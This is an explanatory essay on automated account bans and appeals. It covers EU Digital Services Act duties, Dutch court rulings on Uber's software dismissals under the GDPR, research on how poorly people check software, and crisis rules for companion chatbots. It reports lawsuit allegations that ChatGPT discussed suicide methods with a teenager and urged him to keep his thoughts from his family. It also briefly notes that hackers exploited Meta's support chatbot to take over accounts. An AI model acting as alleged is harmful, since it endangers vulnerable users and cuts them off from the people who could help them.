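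| Internal complaint (Article 20) | A free review that software alone may not decide | The user has at least six months to complain; the company must answer in a timely way |
| Outside dispute body (Article 21) | A non-binding decision from a certified independent body | Normally 90 days, or up to 180 in very complex cases |

Article 17 requires the company to give the facts behind the ban, name the law or rule the user broke, and explain why the content broke it. The company also has to disclose how it used automated means, including whether software detected the content. A notice that mentions fraud but no particular post gives the Hansons little to answer, and probably isn't as specific as the Act requires.

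Companies don't have to send a statement of reasons for deceptive commercial content posted in high volume, since explaining each removal to a spam network would be pointless. But if a company mistakes a busy small business for a spam network, this exception may mean the owner doesn't get the explanation that would help her correct the mistake.

Article 20 requires the platform to handle appeals diligently and not arbitrarily, under the supervision of qualified staff and not solely by automated means. The platform must reverse the ban if the complaint shows good grounds. Otherwise, it must give reasons and tell the user about the outside bodies. Meta rejected Hanson's appeal after a week and told her, "You cannot request another review of this decision." That may have been true of Meta's own process, but an EU user could still go to an outside body.

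It isn't clear whether a person considered her appeal. Constantin describes it as automated, while Notebookcheck notes that Meta says humans handle these decisions. The Act doesn't entitle users to know who reviewed an appeal, how long the review took or what the reviewer saw. A company could try to comply by having an employee click to confirm the software's answer. Uber drivers have gone to court over a similar question about automated decisions under data protection law.

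The outside body in Article 21 is the strongest check on a poor internal review, because it does not work for the platform. The user chooses from bodies certified by national regulators and pays little or nothing. If the user wins, the platform pays the fees, and a user who loses doesn't have to cover the platform's costs unless she acted in bad faith. The platform has to cooperate in good faith but may ignore the result, and the user would then have to go to court. A win may also come too late if the company has already deleted the user's photos. None of these articles expressly requires the company to keep a banned user's data until the dispute ends.

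Article 23 requires platforms to suspend people who frequently post obviously illegal content, after a warning and for a reasonable time. The platform has to consider the number of violations, their share of everything the user posted, how serious they were and, where possible, what the user intended. This would be a sensible model for every ban, and Instagram lacks a temporary suspension. But Article 23 does not guarantee a warning before every ban, because companies can still impose other measures under their own rules. They have to apply those rules proportionately and with regard for users' rights.

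The Act also requires platforms to report how many complaints they receive and how many decisions they reverse. The largest platforms' reversal rates have the same weakness as Anthropic's appeal figures because they leave out users who never appeal. The Board's proposed figures would separate bans for a single violation from bans for accumulated strikes, and would name the rule behind each single-violation ban. Adding them would make it easier to spot a classifier that wrongly accuses parents of exploiting their children.

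### How far these duties reach chatbots

The European Commission, which supervises the largest services under the Act, designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, the extra duties apply by January 2027. They include assessing and reducing risks to users' mental well-being and fundamental rights.

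That does not give a banned ChatGPT user the appeal that a banned Instagram user has. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026) that the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU. They consider it an open question whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function separately, but argue that it could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess anyway.

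Articles 20, 21 and 23 apply to online platforms, which store material and spread it to the public at their users' request. Social networks do this, but a chatbot doesn't spread a user's private conversation to the public. Article 17 applies more broadly, to any service that stores information for its users, which arguably includes a chatbot with saved chats. On this reading, a banned chatbot user in the EU may be entitled to reasons for the ban but not to a human review of a complaint. The answer could differ for features that let users publish something, such as a customised chatbot that anyone can find and use.

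It is even less clear whether an ended chat counts as a restriction. Article 17 covers the termination of a service "in whole or in part" because of illegal content or a breach of the company's terms, and closing one chat ends a small part of the service. Anthropic's rule against cruelty makes it easier to treat an ended chat as a response to a breach. But a company could reasonably argue that the service hasn't ended for a user who can immediately open another chat.

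The wording supports either view. A company could avoid most of the argument by adding a line to the closed chat that names the rule and links to an explanation. This would be easy and would help a playwright whom the model had mistaken for a bully, but it would not give the playwright an appeal under Article 20.

For Samir, the duty to assess risks may matter more than a notice. A chatbot that regularly closes conversations with people in distress plausibly puts their mental well-being at risk, and OpenAI would have to assess that risk if the chat function counts as a related system. Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study such risks. The researchers could measure how often its software wrongly flags jokes as threats, but neither their research nor a risk assessment would reopen anyone's account.

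### Scale, fraud and child safety

Meta's best argument for automation is that people make mistakes too. Its spokesman Daniel Roberts said its new moderation tools make 13 per cent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 per cent more violations. He also pointed out that Meta's older tools banned all five accounts in the *Times* investigation, so those cases are weak evidence against the new tools.

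If his figures are right, it would be a mistake to go back to having people make every initial decision. Suppose staff would wrongly ban 1,000 users (an invented number) and the new software would wrongly ban 870. With the software, 130 more people would keep their accounts, but the other 870 would still need an appeal, and they could end up worse off if the company removed the staff who used to handle appeals. Constantin reports that Meta announced in March 2026 that AI would take on more of both the bans and the appeals, and that months later it laid off thousands of people, including some who did this work.

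Even at large scale, it is easier to have people review appeals than decide every ban, because most banned users never appeal. Suppose a network bans a million accounts a month and 4 per cent of the owners appeal, slightly more than the rate for Anthropic's bans. If each review takes 15 minutes and a reviewer works 130 hours a month, 77 people could decide all 40,000 appeals. If a fifth of the owners appealed, the company would need about 385 reviewers. These numbers are invented, and some cases would take much longer, but a large company could afford a department of that size.

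Fraud is a harder problem, because thieves can appeal too. In May 2026 hackers used Meta's AI customer-service chatbot against 34,000 Instagram accounts. If a support system restores access too readily, a persuasive thief can use it to take over a stranger's account, so Meta has good reason to ask for proof of identity and refuse some requests. But refusing everyone is also dangerous, as in Rodney's case, because owners who have lost their accounts to hackers are among those who most need help. Telling owners from thieves takes evidence, and a human reviewer can ask for more when the first document isn't enough.

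Child safety is the strongest reason to close an account before hearing from its user. The Annapurna Express' *Meta faces backlash over erroneous Instagram and Facebook bans* cites a BBC report that Meta removed 635,000 accounts in July 2025 over sexualised content involving children. Leaving such accounts active for a week while their owners argued their case could allow serious abuse to continue. But if Meta was right about 99% of the accounts, it still wrongly accused about 6,350 people, who could lose friends or a job as a result.

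The urgency justifies a fast ban but doesn't excuse a careless review of the appeal. Once the company has locked the account, the user can't use it to reach a child, so a reviewer can spend an hour on the case without increasing that danger. Review does burden staff, who may have to look at images of abuse. Software could reasonably handle exact matches with known images, while people review disputed family videos and accounts with signs of hacking. Archer needed somebody to watch her video after she objected, which would not have required the company to delay enforcement.

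### What an appeal needs

Users first need a reason specific enough to answer. Hanson knew which rule was at issue but not which post, and Ault knew neither. If the company names the post and the time it appeared, a user whose account was hacked can show that she was elsewhere or that the login came from another country. The Oversight Board recommends letting users write their own explanation and choose labels for it, such as news reporting or satire, and a label for jokes would have suited Dana.

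Someone who can reverse the ban must then read the explanation. The Board warns against running the same decision through the same automated process and expecting a different result. A company could still let software grant appeals when the mistake is obvious, such as when a bug has affected thousands of accounts, but require a person to approve any final refusal. This would limit the cost without letting software reject people like Ault within minutes. The reviewer would also need the full context and enough time.

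The appeal needs a deadline because delay can do as much damage as a refusal. Talon Doak, a DJ in Calgary, told CTV News (2026) that Meta had estimated one to two days for his appeal and that he had heard nothing after about 130 days. CTV News also interviewed Jennifer Gaskell, an Ontario travel agent who relies on Instagram to find new clients. A business like hers could lose a season's bookings while it waits. Article 20 of the DSA requires a timely answer but doesn't set a number of days, so long delays are still possible. A fixed limit would work better if missing it had a consequence. For example, the company could be required to restore the account in read-only mode until it decides, unless there is a serious safety risk. The Board proposes read-only mode as a milder penalty for posts that break the rules, but the mode would also let users like Ault see their photos and find their friends'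 contact details during an appeal.

Finally, winning an appeal has to restore what the user lost. The company has to keep the photos, messages and followers until every route of appeal has ended, including appeals to any outside body. It also has to remove the mistaken flag or strike from its records, or the same automated rule can ban the user again. After the BBC asked about a dress shop owner's Instagram accounts, Meta restored them, then suspended her personal account again five minutes later. An influencer in the *Times* investigation regained his account, lost it again within days over copyright, and then got it back.

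## Uber drivers dismissed by software and what counts as a human decision

The Digital Services Act forbids platforms to leave appeals to software alone, but it doesn't specify how much a person has to do for a decision to count as human. Dutch judges have had to answer that question in a case against Uber. Four drivers from Britain and Portugal sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters, after the company cut them off for fraud. They argued that software had dismissed them. Uber replied that its staff had reviewed every case.

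The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have serious consequences for a person, so the outcome depended on whether Uber's reviewers had really taken part in the decisions to dismiss them.

### What Uber could show about its reviewers

BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, describes how Uber messaged each driver to say that it had deactivated their account for fraud and would not reactivate it. Three of the four messages gave no details of the alleged fraud. The drivers lost their income from Uber and, as the court noted, the chance to earn back what they had invested in the work. An accusation of fraud could also put a taxi licence at risk, and Uber had warned that it might inform the police.

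The accusations began with software that checked drivers' behaviour against dozens of rules. *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024) discusses the judgment, which gives the example of a driver who repeatedly cancels rides within a short time. Uber's software treats this as a possible sign of "cancellation fraud", but a phone that keeps crashing could also be the cause, so someone has to investigate.

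Uber said that two members of its risk team in Kraków, Poland, looked at facts beyond the software's signal, followed internal protocols, and could deactivate an account only if both agreed. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this description and ruled that people had been meaningfully involved in the decisions, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*.

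The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that ruling for three of the drivers on 4 April 2023. It found that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the case, quotes the court as saying that Uber never made clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had. Uber also failed to explain how these reviewers had influenced the outcome, and there was no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples of, or figures on, drivers the risk team had spoken to before making a temporary block permanent.

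The remaining driver lost. Uber had interviewed that driver before the deactivation, and the court thought this made real human involvement plausible enough.

Uber relied on the same two-person procedure in both courts, but the appeal judges wanted evidence that the review was more than a formality. They did not find that the reviewers had ignored the files. The two employees in Kraków may have examined and debated each driver's cancellations carefully. If so, Uber lost because it couldn't prove it, and a few lines of notes on each case might have changed the result.

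The interview was useful evidence partly because a driver can tell the reviewer something the software never received, such as that his phone crashed, and the reviewer can then check it. But an interview can also be symbolic if the interviewer has already decided, so the court set a fairly low standard in the losing driver's case.

Uber maintained that people had made the decisions. In a statement that TaxiPoint published, the company said the rulings concerned only "a few specific drivers" it had deactivated between 2018 and 2020.

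### The penalties that followed

The court ordered Uber to give the three drivers the personal data behind its decisions, so that they could check whether the data were accurate and the processing lawful. According to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch legal commentary, Uber also had to explain the decisions by disclosing the factors it took into account and, in general terms, how much weight each carried. Uber objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court replied that Uber could protect its secrets by giving a partial explanation, and that refusing to explain anything was disproportionate.

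Uber still didn't give an adequate explanation after a court ordered one. In October 2023 the District Court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties over two of the drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay, according to *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* by ADCU, the drivers' union. ADCU says the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information. The court did accept Uber's explanation of a third driver's dismissal, as Silicon Republic's *Uber fined for failing to explain AI firing of drivers* (2023) reports. The penalties were for failing to explain and did not compensate the drivers for lost work. They show why Bovens insists on possible consequences, since the earlier court order had not been enough to make Uber explain adequately.

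In a separate case, a French human rights group complained in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers, and the Dutch data protection authority took over because of Uber's Amsterdam headquarters. In August 2026 the authority imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions between 2018 and 2022 and for telling drivers too little about them. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* says suspected fraud or low customer ratings led to automatic temporary deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation. The authority says Uber has since stopped.

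Uber disputes part of this. According to Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated a permanent deactivation. Uber also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year and leaves out everyone suspended on suspicion of fraud, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income.

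Uber has appealed, and the final sum could be much smaller. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* cites an analysis that found courts had annulled or companies were contesting close to 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in announced GDPR fines.

The appeal may not settle how much human review is enough. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French data protection regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to the "complete absence of human intervention". In the earlier 2023 case, Uber said that two people had agreed on each dismissal, but the judges still treated the decisions as fully automated. That ruling is therefore more useful to a company that employs reviewers but gives them little to do.

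The French drivers receive no money from the fine. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a class action for compensation. A Dutch foundation has brought another collective action under Article 22, but it concerns how Uber's software sets pay and allocates rides (summarised in WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*).

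### What Article 22 covers

Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision that software makes alone if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get a human involved, give their side and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

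The EU's Court of Justice first interpreted Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. After a lender refused a woman credit, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score, and it gave her only a general description. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. According to Biber, the court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, rejected this argument in March 2023, reasoning that the lender's step could be a formality if the score had already largely settled the matter.

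The judges agreed in December 2023. They ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, the agency could have said it made no decision, and the lender could have said it didn't know how the score worked. The Houston teachers faced this problem with their district and its software vendor.

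The ruling could also affect chatbots. Suppose the provider's classifier scores Samir's messages for abuse, and the operator of his companion app bans everyone above a certain score. The operator could blame the classifier, and the provider could reply that it only supplied a number. If the SCHUFA reasoning applies, the provider's score may count as a decision, and Samir could ask the provider how it calculated the score.

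In February 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complicated formula would not be enough, because she could not have understood it. The court suggested that it might help to tell her how different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the information to a regulator or judge, who weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation.

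For Dana, an explanation of that kind could be one sentence saying that her account would still be open if not for the remark about burning down the office.

Metikoš points out that the Court of Appeal's Uber ruling limits the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. Austria's data protection authority, however, has granted an explanation in a case where a person was involved. If the Dutch reading is right, a company no longer has to explain its software once it adds a real reviewer, even one who relies heavily on what the software found. Metikoš prefers the Austrian reading, which seems better because a person's involvement doesn't make a score any easier for the user to contest.

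The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law published in November 2025. The article would become a list of conditions under which companies may make automated decisions. According to PPC Land, a company could rely on software alone even where a person could have made the decision. That would make the exception for contracts much easier to use. People would keep the rights to human involvement and to contest a decision, so the main effect would be that a person gets involved after the decision instead of before it. The change was still a proposal when the Dutch authority fined Uber in August 2026. Britain made a similar change to its own version of the law in 2025.

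### Whether losing a chatbot account counts

Dana's ban was fully automated, because a classifier and a rule closed her account within seconds. It is harder to say whether the ban had a legal or similarly significant effect on her.

A permanent ban arguably has a legal effect because it ends a contract. The Court of Appeal relied on this reasoning in the drivers' case, along with their loss of income, and guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 list the cancellation of a contract as an example of a legal effect. Read literally, the guidelines would cover almost every permanently banned subscriber. Judges may hesitate to apply this reasoning to a free account that the user can quickly replace with a competitor's, even though free accounts also involve contracts.

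The significance of the loss varies much more. A developer who loses a chatbot they use for paid work for a month is in a position similar to a driver's, while someone who used it for recipes is not. Relevant factors under the guidelines include how long the effect lasts and how far it changes a person's circumstances or excludes them from something. The price of the service may matter less than expected, because the Austrian phone contract cost less than many chatbot subscriptions. However, the Court of Justice ruled in that case on the assumption that Article 22 applied, so it isn't strong authority on what counts as significant.

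An ended conversation is the least likely to qualify, because the contract continues and the user can open another chat. Samir's lawyer could argue that his despair made the effect of losing the chat far more serious, but would have to persuade a court to judge the effect by the user's condition at that moment. The company might not have known about his condition, although he had told its chatbot.

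If Article 22 covers a ban, it could give European chatbot users a right to have a person reconsider the decision, which the Digital Services Act probably doesn't. The company would most likely defend the automatic ban as necessary for its contract with the user. A company that relies on that defence must offer human involvement, so an appeal form that leads only to another classifier would not be enough.

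### Stricter rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive of October 2024 gave gig workers clearer rights. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. The requirement has no exception for contracts or consent, and it covers self-employed drivers as well as employees.

The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. It must also name a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the decision with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing with reasons. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if that is impossible, pay adequate compensation. A two-week deadline would have given Doak, the DJ who heard nothing from Meta for about 130 days, an answer some 16 weeks earlier.

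The Directive also closes the gap that Metikoš identified by letting workers demand an explanation of a decision that software merely supported. It protects the people who oversee the software from dismissal or discipline for doing that job. This is sensible, because reviewers who fear for their jobs whenever they disagree with a flag will soon stop doing so.

These duties mean that if a passenger reports an assault at three in the morning, the platform needs somebody awake who can suspend the driver. An hour's delay could endanger another passenger. Uber can easily afford a night shift, but a small delivery company may struggle to. The law could have allowed a short automatic suspension in emergencies, followed by a quick human decision. But the Dutch case shows how a company could abuse such an exception, since many of the decisions at issue there were temporary suspensions.

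Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law, and progress was slow. In August, Szabová (2026) wrote in *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* that the Czech government had published a draft, with its main provisions due to apply from 1 January 2027, a month after the deadline. Germany was still drafting its law in May, according to DLA Piper's *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)* (2026). CMS's *From gig to guarantee* reports that Hungary had taken no steps.

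Delay matters because a directive, unlike the GDPR, doesn't normally bind private companies until a national law puts it into effect. A driver in a country that missed the deadline generally can't use the Directive directly against Uber and has to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. *A window of opportunity at risk* notes that the Directive sets minimum standards and leaves much of the implementation to the states. Drivers' protection may therefore vary between countries even after every government complies.

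### How well people check software

All these rules rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking required of them. He also argued that by offering a safeguard that doesn't work, the policies make it easier to adopt bad software and to blame the person at the end of the process, whom Elish calls a moral crumple zone.

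Green proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then produce evidence that people can oversee it as the agency intends. Under this proposal, the public could examine both the justification and the evidence before the agency starts using the algorithm. Uber would have to test whether two people in Kraków could tell fraud from a faulty phone before it let them dismiss any drivers.

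Later experiments mostly support Green's pessimism. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose job candidates with or without advice from a simulated AI. The main candidates were equally qualified but differed in race. With no advice or neutral advice, people chose candidates of each race at about equal rates. When the AI strongly favoured one race, they followed its advice in up to 90 per cent of cases.

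Following the AI was easy in this experiment because the candidates were equally good and nobody actually lost a job. People who review accounts have more reason to be careful. But they also face many cases without an obvious answer, such as a sentence that could be a joke or a threat, and people seem most willing to let the software decide cases like these.

Expertise doesn't fully solve the problem either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had received 20 hours of training in using AI. Each doctor worked through six cases with a chatbot's advice. For half the doctors, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent on average, compared with 84.9 per cent for those whose advice was correct. The study was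 small and had no comparison group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from missing good advice rather than believing bad advice.

Reviewers' decisions also depend on when they see the AI's opinion. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo and colleagues (2024) had people judge whether defendants were guilty and showed them an AI's opinion either before or after they had decided. Wrong advice did more harm when people saw it first. An account reviewer who opens a case labelled "violence, 97 per cent" also sees the AI's opinion first. A company could hide the score until the reviewer has read the conversation and written down a view, which would cost very little.

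In these studies, people get advice and then decide. An appeal can work better if the reviewer also hears from the user, who may supply information the software never had. Green's criticism therefore applies more strongly to a routine check of flags than to a review like the one Article 22 is supposed to guarantee, in which the person can give their side. Dana still needs a reviewer, but one who reads her explanation before accepting the score.

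### Telling a real review from a symbolic one

Metikoš notes that European data protection guidelines require a reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision. In a March 2025 draft, the Dutch data protection regulator added that reviewers must also use that authority when a case calls for it. These requirements, the Uber ruling and the experiments together suggest five tests that an outsider could apply to any company's reviews.

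| Test | A review is probably symbolic if | What the company could show |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The reviewer can't read the case in the time allowed | Minutes spent on each case, next to its length |
| Information | The reviewer sees only the flag and the score | What the reviewer opened, and what the user said in reply |
| Authority | The reviewer needs permission to disagree | Cases in which the reviewer's view prevailed over the software's |
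| Competence | The reviewer doesn't know the work, the language or the software's usual mistakes | Training records and results on test cases |
| Reversals | The reviewer confirms everything | The reversal rate, next to an independent estimate of the software's errors |

Time is the easiest to check. An hour of chat could contain 5,000 words, which would take about 20 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. In 20 seconds, a reviewer can read about 80 words, enough for Dana's remark and little else. Some cases need less than 20 minutes, but a company that allows an average of 20 seconds can't honestly claim that its staff read the conversations.

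Reviewers with formal authority may still be unable to use it, as the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge suits allege happened at OpenAI. If managers can overrule reviewers without recording a reason, the managers make the decision.

A second reviewer helps only if the two reviewers work independently. Suppose each would spot half of the software's false accusations. If they judge a case independently and both must agree before a driver is dismissed, as Uber said its rule required, a quarter of the false accusations lead to dismissal. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always follows it, half do. Uber's rule could therefore have added strong protection or none, depending on how the staff in Kraków applied it.

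The rate at which reviewers reverse the software's decisions is the most revealing test of whether they are really deciding, but it needs enough cases. A reviewer who reverses one decision in ten on average still has about a 12 per cent chance of confirming 20 in a row. If a reviewer confirms 1,000 in a row, either the software is extremely accurate or the reviewer is approving its decisions without really judging them.

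The right reversal rate depends on the software. In the earlier invented example of a classifier right about only 9 per cent of its flags, a good reviewer would clear about nine flagged users in ten. For exact matches with known images of abuse, a good reviewer might reverse almost nothing. A rate above zero is therefore only a minimum requirement, and managers could meet it by telling staff to reverse any 2 per cent of cases. Reversals can also be mistakes, as OpenAI's decision to lift the ban on Doe's stalker may have been.

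A company can test its reviewers by mixing 100 old cases that experts have judged harmless into the normal queue, with false flags attached, and counting how many the reviewers clear. The review is a real safeguard if they clear 95 and close to symbolic if they clear 10, however experienced they are. The test should also include genuine violations, so that reviewers can't score well by clearing everyone. Uber could have brought results like these to the Court of Appeal, and they would have been far better evidence than a description of its protocols.

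## Users in crisis and the rules for companion chatbots

A good review can restore a driver's account weeks after software closed it, but for a user who is thinking about suicide, a review may come too late. The company behind a companion chatbot therefore has to decide beforehand what the chatbot will do. Closing the chat is dangerous because it may be the only conversation the user is having that night. Keeping it open is also dangerous because the chatbot may deepen the user's despair or give them information they could use to hurt themselves.

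### A chat that nobody stopped

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork, and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August. In the *First Amended Complaint*, their lawyers at Edelson PC, which also represents Doe, allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and urged him to keep his thoughts from his family.

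According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, the suit alleges that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The Raines say that OpenAI could have stopped the conversation, but that none of these flags did so. In Dana's case, a rule turned a single flag into a ban. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports the Raines' claim that the company used the same technology to block requests for copyrighted material. If so, somebody at OpenAI decided which flags should interrupt a user and could explain why self-harm flags were left out.

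The complaint also describes changes to ChatGPT's written instructions. In 2022 the chatbot refused to answer questions about self-harm. In May 2024, the lawyers allege, OpenAI told it to let users feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 the company removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the chatbot to take extra care. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The lawyers blame the February change for the increase, but the timing doesn't prove it, since a boy whose condition was getting worse might have written more anyway.

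The lawyers say OpenAI abandoned refusals because it wanted to keep users engaged. A more charitable explanation is that a flat refusal can leave a desperate person alone, and Anthropic also tells Claude not to end a chat with a user at risk. But the worst allegations concern what ChatGPT wrote to Adam, and a chatbot can stay in a conversation without discussing methods of self-harm or encouraging secrecy. The lawyers call it an unresolvable contradiction to keep talking about self-harm without reinforcing it. That seems too strong, because crisis counsellors do this every day, but OpenAI would still have to show that its model could do it.

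Besides compensation, the parents' suit calls for ChatGPT to end conversations automatically when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, and for age checks and parental controls (Los Angeles Times, 2025). If OpenAI had ended the chat at every score above 90 per cent, it would have interrupted Adam up to 23 times. He could have opened a new chat each time, so this might have achieved little unless OpenAI had also alerted somebody.

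OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer, described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. His history matters for causation, but the referrals are a weaker defence because they suggest that the system repeatedly detected the danger. OpenAI still has to explain why it had no stronger response after dozens of referrals.

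The defendants include OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and "John Doe Employees 1-10", a placeholder for executives, managers and engineers whose names the lawyers don't know and who allegedly helped to cut safety testing short. The placeholder is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands, the difficulty of identifying who is responsible when many people contribute to a decision.

It may be years before a court decides who was responsible. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge combined the management of 13 suits, including the Raines', at the end of January. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the court was still deciding which lawyers would lead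 the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

### How China's rule lost its human takeover

In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and offer emotional interaction (*国家互联网信息办公室就《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见*, 2025). If a user explicitly spoke of carrying out suicide or self-harm, the draft required the company to have a person take over the conversation and to contact the user's guardian or emergency contact.

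Five government departments issued the final Measures on 10 April 2026, which took effect on 15 July. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), an American law firm's summary, says that companies must "intervene" when a user is in crisis and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), confirms that the Measures no longer require a human to take over the conversation. Article 13 requires "necessary measures" once a user clearly shows a life-threatening state, such as providing assistance, which software could presumably do.

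| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final Measures, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A user speaks of carrying out suicide | A person takes over the chat, and the company calls a guardian or emergency contact | The company intervenes and calls a guardian or emergency contact |
| Who must supply a contact | Minors and older people | All users |
| A major safety risk | The company restricts or ends service to the user concerned | The company restricts or stops the service if the service itself is the risk |
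| Appeals | Only for users whom the company treats as minors | For users in general |
| Fines under these rules | None | Up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) |

The first two rows together shift work from the company's staff to the user's family. A mother called at three in the morning has no training and may live hours away. But the call could be the most useful step for a boy whose parents don't know what he is telling a chatbot, and it would have addressed the secrecy alleged in the Raine case. It could also endanger a teenager whose parents are the reason for his despair, and the Measures make no exception for him.

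The change in the third row removes a conflict in the draft. A company might have read its duty to cut off a user with "major safety hazards" as applying to someone suicidal, while another article required it to bring a person into the chat. Under the final version, a company no longer has that reason to cut Samir off.

Neither text explains why the regulators dropped the takeover requirement, and no official explanation seems to be public. The most likely reason is cost, since a popular app would need trained staff at all hours. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction*, a commentary on the draft, predicted that companies would find it extremely difficult to put its provisions into practice, though its example was the special mode for minors. The regulators may also have worried about strangers reading intimate chats. The change makes it harder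 to find out who was responsible for a failure. Under the draft, an investigator could have asked which employee took over and when, but now the company can answer that its software intervened.

The appeals duty in Article 21 would be more useful to someone like Dana if she used a service the Measures cover. The company must offer an easy way to appeal, set a clear procedure and time limits for replying, and tell the user the result. But it chooses the time limits itself, and the article doesn't require a person to decide the appeal.

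The fines apply only where other laws set no penalty. They start at 10,000 yuan for a company that refuses to correct a violation or commits a serious one, and rise to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan for violations that harm somebody's life or health. For a large company, these amounts are trivial next to the €825 million that the Dutch authority demanded from Uber. Regulators can also order a company to stop offering the service, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

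The Measures exclude customer service, work assistants and learning tools, unless they involve continuing emotional interaction. That boundary is hard to apply to a general chatbot because a person's use can change, as Adam Raine's did after beginning with geometry and chemistry. The division of duties is also unclear when one company runs the companion app and another supplies the model. *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026) criticises the Measures for not making clear whom they regulate and proposes separate duties for direct and indirect providers. In Samir's case, the app's operator would be the direct provider and would hold his emergency contact, while the other firm's model would have to detect the emergency.

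### What American states require

American legislators have mostly avoided telling companies how to intervene. 辛 (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft with laws in New York and California and finds that the American approach lets users decide their relationship with a chatbot, and the law intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, summarises California's companion chatbot law, SB 243. Under SB 243, an operator may not let a companion chatbot talk to users unless the operator has a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish its details. From July 2027, operators must also send annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention,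 which will post data from them online. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

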